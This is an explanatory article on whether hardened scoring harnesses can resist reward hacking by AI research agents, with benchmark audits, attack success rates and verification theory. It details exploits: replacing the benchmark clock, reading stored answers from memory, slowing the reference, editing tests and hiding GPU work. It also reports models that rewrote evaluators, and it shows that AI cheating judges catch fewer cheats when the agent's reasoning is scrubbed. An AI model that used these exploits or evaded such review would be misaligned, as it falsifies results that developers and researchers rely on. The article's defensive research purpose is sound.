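# Can hardened scoring harnesses keep pace with more capable AI research agents?

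## What is a scoring harness, and how is one hardened?

A scoring harness is the code, data and computing environment that turn an AI system's work into a score. AI developers use harnesses to train and compare models, because the models produce more than people can check by hand. Many harnesses now score research agents, which are AI systems that do research or engineering tasks in many steps, using tools such as a command line and a code editor. A research agent might train a small model, test a method or speed up software, and the harness reports an error rate, a count of passed tests or a running time.

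Agents sometimes earn a high score without doing the task as intended. A way of doing this is called an exploit, and using one, in a test or in training, is called reward hacking. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had rewritten the scoring code or found the answer the harness compared their work against. Hardening means changing a harness so that exploits fail while honest solutions still pass. Whether hardening can keep up with better agents is an open question. Agents have the advantage of needing only one hole that nobody foresaw, but harness designers benefit from the fact that checking a result is often easier than producing it.

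### One task from start to score

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so a faster kernel saves money. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, is a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for writing fast kernels. In a typical task, the agent receives a reference program, such as one that multiplies two matrices, and has to write a kernel that gives the same output in less time.

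The agent drafts a kernel, times it, revises it and submits. The grader in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shows what happens next. It first tries to compile the kernel, and a kernel that does not compile scores zero. It then runs the kernel and the reference program on the same test inputs, and no number in the kernel's output may differ from the reference's by 0.001 or more. A single failed input also means zero. This step matters because a wrong kernel usually does not crash, according to *CompoundingKernel* (2026). It just returns wrong numbers, possibly very fast. Finally the grader runs the kernel 3 times to warm up and 100 times against the clock, takes the median time, and divides the running time of a standard baseline by it:

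speedup = baseline time / kernel time

If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 4, the speedup is 2.5.

The harness here has five parts: the instruction, the workspace in which the agent writes and runs code, the scoring code, the reference data (the correct outputs and the baseline's time), and the channel through which the agent's output reaches the scoring code. The channel is easy to overlook, but the harness has to run a kernel to score it, so code that the agent wrote executes during scoring.

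### How the parts fail

If the clock is an ordinary function inside the same running program as the kernel, the submitted code can replace it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its worked example. The replacement clock returns zero elapsed time, so the speedup comes out as infinite for a kernel with no optimisation at all. METR saw a blunter case of altered scoring code when o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, replaced the evaluator on a programming-contest task with one that always gave full marks.

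The agent may instead read the answer. A harness that compares outputs has to keep the correct output somewhere, and METR found that on a GPU task, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for it and returned what it found. Sometimes the agent doesn't need to search. *Kevin* (2025) reports that KernelBench ran the reference first and then let the tested kernel reuse the same memory for its output. The correct numbers were still there, so a kernel that computed only part of the result passed.

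A bad solution can pass an incomplete check without any tampering. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that KernelBench tested each task on a single input configuration, so a kernel could fit that case and fail on every other. Some tasks also had answers that hardly depended on the input. One took the mean of a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers to add up to one, so the mean is the same for every list of a given length. Returning that constant isn't obviously cheating, since a good engineer might do the same, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the task.

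A harness can mismeasure speed even when the output is correct. A GPU works through queues of jobs while the main program carries on, so a timer that covers only one queue misses work in another. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found agents that used this gap, and others that computed the result once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. Speedup is a ratio, so an agent can also inflate it by slowing the reference program. In one case from Zhong and colleagues, an agent did this without changing its own kernel, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

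Last, the agent can leave the workspace. With open internet access it could download somebody else's fast kernel and submit that.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups these failures into two broader categories. Its *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that gives the solution away, as when it reads the answer or leaves the workspace. In grader gaming, which covers the other failures, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. The definition leaves out what the model understood or meant because, according to CAISI's *Background*, only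 the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how a panel of AI reviewers scored transcripts from CAISI's old evaluation logs for cheating, after which people confirmed the successful cases. Successful cheating was rare. It occurred in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where agents found published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents must repair real software, they succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and by disabling checks in 0.2%. The rate reached 4.8% on an internal set of tasks about known security flaws, because agents could crash the target server by brute force without using the flaw. Attempts were much more common than successes. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified but gained nothing,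 because the harness restores those files before grading.

### The main repairs

Restoring the files is a small fix, and most of the others are about as simple. The table matches the fixes to the failures on the GPU task.

| Failure | On the GPU task | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code altered | The kernel's code replaces the clock | Isolation |
| Answer read | The kernel returns the stored reference output | Restricted access, isolation |
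| Incomplete check satisfied | The kernel works for one input only | Stronger checks, unpredictable inputs |
| Measurement distorted | Work runs where the timer misses it, or the kernel reuses an old result | Stronger checks, unpredictable inputs |
| Workspace left | The agent downloads a published kernel | Restricted access |

Isolation means scoring the output in a separate environment that the agent cannot change. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, put the scoring code in a fresh sandbox and copy in only the files named in a list, the output specification. If the list is too broad, the agent can still tamper with the scoring. On one software-repair task, the harness at first copied the whole project folder, so the agent's altered tests came in with its solution and replaced the real ones. Isolating a kernel is harder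 than isolating a data file, because the harness has to run the kernel. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process and prepare the reference outputs and timings elsewhere.

A harness can restrict the agent's access by blocking the internet or keeping reference data off the agent's machine. *Kevin* closed the memory loophole by running the tested kernel before the reference, so the reference's answer was not yet in memory for the kernel to reuse.

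Stronger checks are more varied. The harness can test more input shapes, tighten the tolerance, wait for every queue to finish before it stops the timer, or verify that nobody has replaced the timing functions. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) marks a submission as incorrect if no GPU kernel actually ran. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further and runs the kernel inside a complete AI framework, where a stale or late result harms the model's accuracy or shows up as delay.

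Physics supplies another check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example with two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying them takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. The GPU in the example can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the relevant number format, so no standard multiplication can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that seems to has broken the measurement. Lin and colleagues build such limits into the score. With T_b for the baseline's time, T_k for the kernel's and T_SOL for the hardware limit, the score is

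S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline gets 0.5 and one at the limit gets 1. A time below the limit triggers an inspection. This check catches only absurd speedups, because a kernel that fakes a modest one still has a time well above the limit.

To stop agents from reusing memorised or stored answers, the harness draws fresh random inputs from a seed that the agent cannot guess. Lin and colleagues also shift the inputs to new memory addresses before each timed run, because agents had used the address to recognise an input they had already processed.

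Lin and colleagues ban the use of multiple queues altogether, accepting that this repair also rules out some legitimate designs. They still have an AI judge read every submission and a person review any kernel proposed as a new baseline, because new exploits keep turning up.

### Measuring resistance

To test a harness, researchers tell an agent to cheat and count how often it succeeds. The success rate depends heavily on how much the agent knows. In a blind attack, the agent gets only the task instruction and the workspace. In a hinted attack, it also gets descriptions of known exploits. In a source-aware attack, it can read the scoring code but not change it. On a task where agents could cheat by slowing down the reference program, none of Zhong and colleagues' 49 blind attempts found that exploit, while source-aware agents used it twice. The researchers regard the blind attack as the realistic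 one because an agent under evaluation normally cannot see the scoring code. But *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes live GPU competitions in which the scoring code is public.

The attack success rate is the share of these deliberate attempts that earn the score. Researchers measure it per run or per task, and a task counts as broken if at least one run succeeds. The per-task rate is never lower and is often much higher. Before any hardening, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of blind runs on the 102 command-line tasks that Zeng and colleagues drew from Terminal Bench, but it broke 68.6% of the tasks in three tries each. If every task were equally easy to break, three tries at 43.5% would have broken about 82% of them (1 − 0.565³), so the successes clustered on the weaker tasks.

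Agents instructed to cheat sometimes pass by solving the task honestly. In an audit by Zhong and colleagues, such agents passed 4,848 times, and an AI judge classed only 75% of the passes as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. Counting every pass as a cheat therefore overstates the cheating rate, and a rate based on a judge's labels is affected by the judge's mistakes.

The honest pass rate is the share of genuine attempts at the task that the harness accepts. The attack success rate means little without it, because a harness that rejects every submission also stops every attack. Zhong and colleagues' automatic repairs to a KernelBench task stopped every test attack, but they also blocked the standard way of loading a custom kernel. As a result, the repaired harness rejected every honest kernel from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the original had accepted 98%. Loosening two of the repairs brought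 the rate back to 98% and let no attacks through.

The attempt rate is how often an agent tries to cheat when nobody has asked it to. It reflects what the agent tends to do when there is a way to cheat, rather than its ability to cheat. When Lin and colleagues used agents to produce fast baselines, their checks flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking. This is a rough attempt rate, and it leaves out any cheating the checks missed. The rate of false scores in ordinary use depends on both the attempt rate and the share of attempts that work. If an agent tries to cheat in 2% of runs and half of those attempts work, 1% of its scores are false.

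### Why a false score matters

When a harness is used to measure a model, a false score overstates what the model can do outside the test. It also distorts comparisons between models, because loopholes in effect penalise those that follow the intent of the instructions, as CAISI notes.

Exploits can do lasting damage in training, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever earned reward and so makes it more likely to repeat a successful exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) warns that rewards open to gaming can also reinforce wider misbehaviour, including sabotage of code and of oversight.

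The third use is accepting a research result. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outsiders examined the kernels, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some were bogus. The company then apologised, saying in a statement printed with *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that its system had found a memory exploit that let it skip the correctness check in a number of cases. The researchers had believed their harness and had not set out to deceive anyone. Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI later returned to the problem and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times on KernelBench, which fell to 1.49 once they excluded the tasks with loopholes.

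### What keeping pace would mean

A harness keeps pace if it holds the attack success rate of each new model low, with defences built before that model arrived and with the honest pass rate unchanged. More formally, let H be the harness as it stood on some date and H₀ the same harness before hardening. For every model M released after that date,

attack success rate of M on H ≤ ε, and honest pass rate of M on H ≈ honest pass rate of M on H₀

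where ε is a small number fixed in advance. Patching a hole after a new model has used it doesn't count. That is catching up, and the scores from the interval are already in somebody's results table or training run.

The right ε depends on the use. An attack success rate of 1% per run barely moves a benchmark average. In training, however, an agent may try the same task many times. Over 100 independent tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 63% chance of at least one successful attack (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which training then reinforces. Evaluators also have to state the kind of attack, because a harness can withstand blind attacks but fail against source-aware ones.

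Because nobody can test a harness against models that don't exist yet, Zhong and colleagues, and later Zeng and colleagues, harden it with a weaker model and then attack it with a stronger one. This is the nearest thing to a direct test, but it assumes that the step from the weaker model to the stronger one resembles the step from today's best model to its successor. That assumption would fail if the successor found a new kind of exploit, and the test could not reveal this in advance.

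## Does a single overlooked hole defeat the defender?

The pessimistic case against hardening comes from a near-proverb in computer security, which a University of Twente lecture quotes from Howard and LeBlanc's textbook *Writing Secure Code*. The defender has to protect every point, stay alert all the time and play by the rules, and can prepare only for known attacks. The attacker can pick the weakest point, look for unknown attacks and ignore the rules, and doesn't have to stay alert. If the same holds for scoring harnesses, the designers have to close every hole while an agent has to find only one, so a capable enough agent always wins.

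The point about rules applies well here. An agent can submit anything, but the designer has to keep accepting honest work. The KernelBench repairs that rejected every honest kernel from Gemini 3.1 Pro show how easily a designer can fail to do that.

The point about vigilance applies poorly to evaluations. A criminal can attack a bank's website at any hour, but an agent runs only when the evaluator starts it and gets as many tries as the evaluator allows. Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind agent doesn't even learn whether its attack worked. The evaluator loses much of this advantage during training, because the agent gets a great many tries and a reward after each.

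Defenders can stop some attacks that nobody has described yet, because isolation and unpredictable inputs block whole classes of exploits. But the designer still has to decide where the boundary goes, and can get that wrong. SWE-bench Verified restores its own test files before grading, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the harness left in place any new files the agent had created, and that one such file could make every test report a pass.

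### A million bugs

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* quantifies the attacker's advantage with an example. A large program has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds 10,000 bugs, but that is only 1% of the total, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which is ten times what his inputs imply.) The defender will therefore probably miss the attacker's bug despite testing for 10,000 times as many hours.

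This result depends on there being a huge number of holes, and on different testers finding different ones. Anderson notes that the defender may escape it if a single fix removes many bugs at once, or if the part of the system that security depends on is small enough to check completely. He doubted that software companies would build such a small core, because it makes applications harder to write and so drives developers away.

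Harness designers can limit what they have to defend, because a scoring program can be short as long as it doesn't depend on everything else on the agent's machine. Zhong and colleagues collected eight publicly reported attacks on Terminal Bench, and all eight tampered with the environment the scoring code ran in, such as the programs it called. Isolation puts most of that environment out of the agent's reach.

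Zhong and colleagues also dispute that different testers find different holes, at least when the testers are AI models. Models of the same generation learn from similar data and tend to come up with the same exploits, so a defender who attacks a harness with one of them will probably find the holes that another would. This helps in evaluating today's models but much less in keeping pace, because the next generation may well come up with other exploits.

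### Many runs, one result

Agents rarely get only one try. If a run finds an exploit with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and N = 50, this is about 39%. To bring it down to 1% over the same 50 runs, the designer would have to cut p to about 0.02%, or one run in 5,000.

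The harm also depends on how the researcher uses the 50 results. If the task is to write a fast kernel, the researcher may keep only the fastest. Legitimate kernels might run two or three times as fast as the baseline, while one that has tampered with the timer can report a speedup in the thousands, so the researcher keeps the exploit whenever one occurs. Although only 1% of the runs are false, 39% of the results that researchers keep are false. Taking the median run would avoid this, but it would also discard the fastest legitimate kernels.

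On a pass/fail task, the damage from an exploit depends on how hard the task is. If half of all runs pass honestly and another 1% pass by an exploit, about 2% of the passes are false, but if the agent can't pass the task honestly, all of them are. Passes are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, where they would be most interesting.

### Why successes cluster

The formula works for a single task. It goes wrong if one applies it to a whole benchmark with the average success rate as p, because some tasks are much easier to cheat on than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the mathematics for repeated attempts in general. If task i has its own success rate p_i, the expected share of tasks with at least one success after N runs is the average, over all tasks, of

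1 − (1 − p_i)^N

Unless all the rates are equal, this average is lower than the formula's result for the average rate. For example, if the rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unbroken after N runs would be 1/(N + 1), which is 25% after three runs. If every task had a rate of 50%, only 12.5% would remain unbroken after three runs. Tasks with very low rates tend to stay unbroken for many runs, which slows the rise in the average.

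GPT-5.6 Sol's successes already clustered in this way before hardening, and the clustering is stronger afterwards. After hardening their 102 command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that did the hardening, make three blind attacks on each. It succeeded in 12.1% of runs. If every task had been equally easy to break, it would have broken 32% of them (1 − 0.879³), but it broke only 17.6%. Its roughly 37 successful runs were all on 18 tasks, where it succeeded about two times in three. Zhong and colleagues' earlier results show the same pattern less strongly. After hardening, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 16.7% of runs and broke 30.3% of 77 tasks, compared with the 42% expected if all were equally easy.

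The defender's job is easier if the holes are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose 18% of the tasks have a hole that the agent finds two times in three, and the rest have none. Then 50 runs per task would still break only 18% of the tasks, whereas the formula with the average rate predicts nearly 100%. The defender could remove the false scores by repairing or dropping 18 of the 102 tasks. Those 18 would be easy to identify, since three test attacks on a task would expose a hole like that 96% of the time.

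This argument assumes that the other 84 tasks have no holes, which three runs per task can't establish. If each of them had a hole that one run in a hundred finds, three runs per task would expose only two or three of these holes, which is hard to distinguish from there being none. But 50 runs per task would break 39% of those tasks, bringing the total to about half of the benchmark. Clustering therefore means that a few bad tasks cause most of the false scores in a small test, but it is weak evidence about what happens when an agent gets many more tries.

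It also helps evaluators more than it helps trainers. A broken task that an evaluator misses adds at most one false pass to the average, but in training, a model can repeatedly earn reward from a hole that works two times in three.

### How common holes are

Three papers by an overlapping group of researchers report on an audit of five sets of command-line tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each task without solving it. They ran more than 40,000 attempts and used an AI judge to separate cheats from honest solutions. They then attacked the 395 suspect tasks again, more thoroughly, and confirmed that 331 were breakable.

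| Audit report | Tasks | Breakable tasks | Share | Breakable in Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 | 18% | 14 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 | 16% | 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 | 22% | 47 |

All three papers report the same 3,632 cheating runs, but their counts of breakable tasks differ, and for Terminal Bench 2.0 they differ a lot. The larger total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because some benchmarks share tasks. It seems safest to say the audit found holes in between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks.

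The true share of exploitable tasks is probably higher, because an audit counts only the holes that its own models could find. Forty thousand attempts on 1,860 tasks is a little over 20 per task, and an exploit that one attempt in a hundred would find has only an 18% chance of turning up in 20 attempts. Later models also find more holes. Before any hardening, Opus 5 broke 87.3% of Zeng and colleagues' 102 tasks in three blind runs per task. Those tasks are a different selection, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

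Many tasks have more than one hole. In one task, the agent has to set up a virtual display that offers three screen resolutions. Agents passed it with fake software packages, with a dummy process posing as the display, and with a fake tool that printed the expected resolutions. Each exploit works on its own, so blocking the fake tool would still leave the task breakable.

In 2,243 of the 3,632 cheating runs in the audit, the agent's solution passed the tests but did no real work, which made this the most common kind of cheating. Only 428 runs involved replacing or altering system programs, and some runs fell into several categories. Isolation does nothing to stop the most common kind, because the agent submits its solution through the proper channel and the tests are too weak to reject it.

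Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, trace where the tested agent's output reaches the scorer, look for eight classes of flaw, and write an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation. Wang and colleagues reported 219 distinct flaws across ten popular benchmarks. BenchJack's exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that one exploit covered only part of them.

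BenchJack reads the scoring code before it attacks. That explains at least part of why it could cheat on nearly all of Terminal Bench, while the blind audit broke 13 to 47 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. BenchJack's result shows that a hole exists, but not how often an agent without the code would find it.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected every task. These usually arose because the agent and the scoring code shared an environment or because the harness accepted output that the agent could alter. Others were oversights. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, did not fail submissions that crashed the scoring function. NetArena, a network-management benchmark, had published 5,000 questions with their answers in its public code.

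These results are bad for the benchmarks but are not strong evidence for the one-hole argument, which is about a defender who has worked carefully and still missed something. The audits mostly examined harnesses that nobody had systematically attacked before release, and found the sort of holes one would expect.

### One fix, many tasks

When tasks share scoring code, a hole in that code affects all of them, and so does its repair. All 100 basic KernelBench tasks use the same scoring code, so an agent that can replace the clock can fake a speedup on every one. Zhong and colleagues hardened the tasks side by side and let the repairing agents share their fixes. Afterwards, the harness for multiplying two square matrices had six kinds of defence, all from work on 13 other tasks. Sharing can also spread mistakes. One repairing agent narrowed a defence that blocked honest kernels, but a later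 update from the shared pool restored the faulty version.

Bercovich and colleagues are less hopeful. They write that the exploits in their collection are specific to each task rather than to the harness, which makes them harder to patch. Both claims can be right, because the benchmarks differ. KernelBench scores all of its hundred kernels the same way, but each Terminal Bench task has its own handwritten tests. A new rule about the clock won't fix a test that accepts a fake display.

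The work of closing task-specific holes grows with the number of tasks, but other people can share it. Terminal Bench 2.1 revised 28 of its 89 tasks after community review, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes the result as having fewer unknown exploits. Some may remain, and the paper's own instruments can't find them because they detect only exploits that its researchers planted.

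### Layers and the cost of cheating

Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that the proverb that a single hole defeats the defender is false and harmful, because it treats every system as either secure or insecure. In his view, defenders win when breaking in costs more than it's worth. Sandboxes, for example, force the attacker to find several holes that work together, even though they don't remove any.

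Layering defences can make an exploit much less likely to succeed. An exploit that must get past three defences, with a one-in-five chance at each, succeeds 0.8% of the time if the three are independent. They often aren't, since an agent that can get past one defence is more likely to get past the next. The probabilities also multiply only when an exploit has to get past every defence, and several of the six on KernelBench aren't layered this way. The unpredictable inputs and the timing checks, for example, block different exploits, so an agent that gets past either one may already have its false speedup.

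Layered defenses also need the agent and the scorer to run in separate environments. Wang and colleagues' patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but new ones soon got through in harnesses where the two shared an environment.

The argument about attackers' effort needs some adjustment for AI agents, because a burglar can move on to a less protected house, whereas an agent's alternative to cheating is to do the task. Wang and colleagues start from the observation that agents tend to take the easiest route to a high score, whether that means solving the task or exploiting the harness. If so, an imperfect harness is enough as long as cheating is harder than honest work. This is a realistic goal for tasks the agent can do, but when it can't do the task, only a perfect harness would keep cheating from being the easier route.

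### Throwing out suspicious results

Gaynor's best point is that when the defender watches for intruders, a single mistake can expose the attacker. Evaluators can likewise read the record of a run and discard the score if they find that the agent exploited the harness.

Bercovich and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 detects cheating by having it score records of cheating and honest runs for suspicion. When the records included the agent's full reasoning, a cheating run scored higher than an honest one 97% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the cheating runs. This fell to 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and to 44% when they left only the agent's actions and their results. The lower figures may be more realistic, because the agents in this test were told to cheat and had no reason to hide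 it.

Even the weaker judge helps with the repeated-run problem. Suppose each of the 50 runs has a 1% chance of an exploit, and the researcher discards every run that the judge flags. The chance that a false result gets through falls from 39% to about 8.5% if the judge catches 82% of cheats, and to about 24% if it catches 44%. The researcher also loses one honest run in 20, which is a small loss if the agent can be run again.

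People can do better still when they keep only the best result, because they have to inspect only the winner and, if it is an exploit, the runner-up. With 50 runs and a 1% exploit rate, the batch contains half an exploit on average, so they will rarely have to inspect more than two results. Selection pushes exploits to the top, but that is also where people will look. This doesn't carry over to training, where every rewarded run affects the model and there are far too many runs for people to read. It also works only if someone inspects the winner and can recognise an exploit, and in Sakana AI's case the people who looked were outsiders.

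## Is checking a research result easier than producing it?

If checking research took much less work than doing it, harness designers could test agents more capable than themselves. Filling in a sudoku, for example, may take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by reading its rows, columns and boxes.

Computer scientists study a formal version of this question. P is, roughly, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

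Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, extended the idea to research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most of the work on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) while people evaluated the results. That plan needs evaluation to be much easier than the research itself. Part of his evidence was peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes its authors more than 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12 hours in total. Yet when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

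This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the committees reject most papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first one accepted. If the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, each accepted about 11.5% that the other rejected. If that was half of its acceptances, each committee accepted about 23% of papers. Two committees that each picked 23% of the papers at random would agree 65% of the time (0.23² + 0.77²). The 12 hours of reviewing produced 77% agreement, which is better than chance, but not by a lot.

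Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's doubts that people could check an advanced AI's proposals. Christiano wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", appealing to practical experience without arguing the point further.

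In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law". For him, the ideal task has an agreed right answer and a check that takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks their quality closely and ranks them instead of just passing or failing them. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key lets anyone mark a hard maths problem. A scoring harness is preparation of this kind, because somebody designs the check carefully once and the program then repeats it with little extra work.

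### "Easier" and "easy"

The comparison with NP is circular. Problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so the comparison can't show whether answers to a given research question are easy to check. For some tasks, producing an answer is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wei's more everyday examples are an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet, which anyone can make up in a minute but which would take years to test.

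One reply is that evaluators can refuse work that is hard to check. If an agent submits a program that might never stop, the evaluator can ask for a simpler one. Harness designers already do something like this. Lin and colleagues, for example, banned multiple GPU queues.

Evaluators also don't have to find every flaw themselves. It is hard to show that a program has no security hole, but evaluators can check a claimed hole by running the attack. AI critics could therefore search for flaws while people or programs confirm what they find. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. BenchJack similarly proved that benchmarks had holes by running exploits against them. However, a search that finds no flaws doesn't show that there are none.

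In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. He suggests that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which would make it possible to delegate work in general. A harness needs checking to be easy, not just easier than doing the work. If a 1,000-hour project takes 100 hours to check, a harness that has to score thousands of runs a day can't spend 100 hours on each.

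Leike himself warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. He noted that Go programs that beat every human player still lose to simple tricks. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* thought this undermined the whole approach, because selecting for research that looks good to a reviewer also selects for research that fools them.

So the claim that checking is easier combines three separate claims: someone knows a check that distinguishes good results from bad ones, the harness runs that check on every submission without using too many resources, and the check still works on submissions that an agent has optimised to pass it. The NeurIPS figures are evidence about whether reviewers can recognise good papers, but they provide little evidence about papers that an agent has optimised to get past reviewers. How far each claim holds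 depends a lot on the kind of result.

### Proofs

Formal proofs come closest to the ideal. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language and a small program checks each one. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it is quick and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. Optimising against the checker doesn't help an agent, since an invalid step stays invalid. The checking program is also the kind of small core that Anderson thought software companies would never build.

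The harness must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem the researcher meant and that the proof adds no assumptions. If the agent writes both the statement and the proof, it can prove something easier.

The larger limitation is that many proofs never reach this form. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its use of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scoring program keeps the best ones. One problem concerns a space with finitely many points and asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found new sets in three dimensions. A second AI system, Deep Think, worked out a formula for their size and a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated a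 proof into Lean.

In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves, and AlphaProof couldn't handle it. The mathematicians also had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand. Lean could in principle check it too, but someone would have to formalise the mathematics behind the proof.

### Numerical constructions

For many of its problems, AlphaEvolve has to produce an object, such as an arrangement of circles or a function, and the harness measures how good it is. No proof is needed at this stage. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a program proposes the centres of the circles and the harness calculates the radius. For equal circles in a square, the largest possible radius is either the shortest distance from any centre to an edge or half the shortest distance between two centres, whichever is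 smaller. There are finitely many distances and the harness computes all of them, which leaves little to exploit apart from rounding errors.

A function is harder to check, because a condition on it may have to hold at infinitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited loose checks instead of finding real solutions. In one of their examples, a condition should hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the harness tests it only at selected points.

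It is easy to see how this goes wrong. Suppose the harness tests the points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. Take a function f that is positive everywhere and replace it with

g(x) = f(x) − A sin²(πNx)

The subtracted term is zero at every tested point, so f and g get the same test result. But halfway between two tested points, g is lower than f by A, which may take it far below zero. A search that scores higher by making the function negative somewhere will tend to produce something like g, without any intention to deceive.

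The designer can fix this with a little more mathematics. If the function can't change by more than L per unit of x, and the tested points are a distance h apart, then no value is more than Lh/2 below the value at the nearest tested point. A function that is at least Lh/2 at every tested point is therefore never negative. But L has to come from a proof, because an estimate made from the same points would miss the same dips. So a reliable check exists, but it is harder to write than the loose one. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of verifier strongly affects what the system finds.

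### Speed and accuracy

A claimed speedup is as broad as a claim about a function at infinitely many points, even though timing a program looks simpler than testing such a function. The new program has to give the right output on every input and run faster on the machines and workloads people will actually use, but a harness can test only a sample of those inputs, machines and workloads.

The optimisation tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, show how much depends on the details. A separate container receives a copy of the agent's workspace and scores it as

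reward = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct, including those of functions the agent optimised in earlier steps, and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Both are otherwise 0. The speedup is the geometric mean over all the functions, and each function counts as at least 1. Suppose the agent makes one function eight times faster and two others half as fast. The true geometric mean is 1.26, but the harness treats the two slower functions as unchanged and gets 2. A timing error in a single function can also be enough. If one function out of ten shows a false speedup of 1,000 and the rest don't change, the mean still doubles.

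The standard way to check a trained model's accuracy is to test it on data it has never seen. Kirgis and colleagues list several benchmarks for research agents that score models roughly this way. The check works only if the agent does not see the answers and cannot use the test to choose between models, and if the data resemble what the model will encounter in use.

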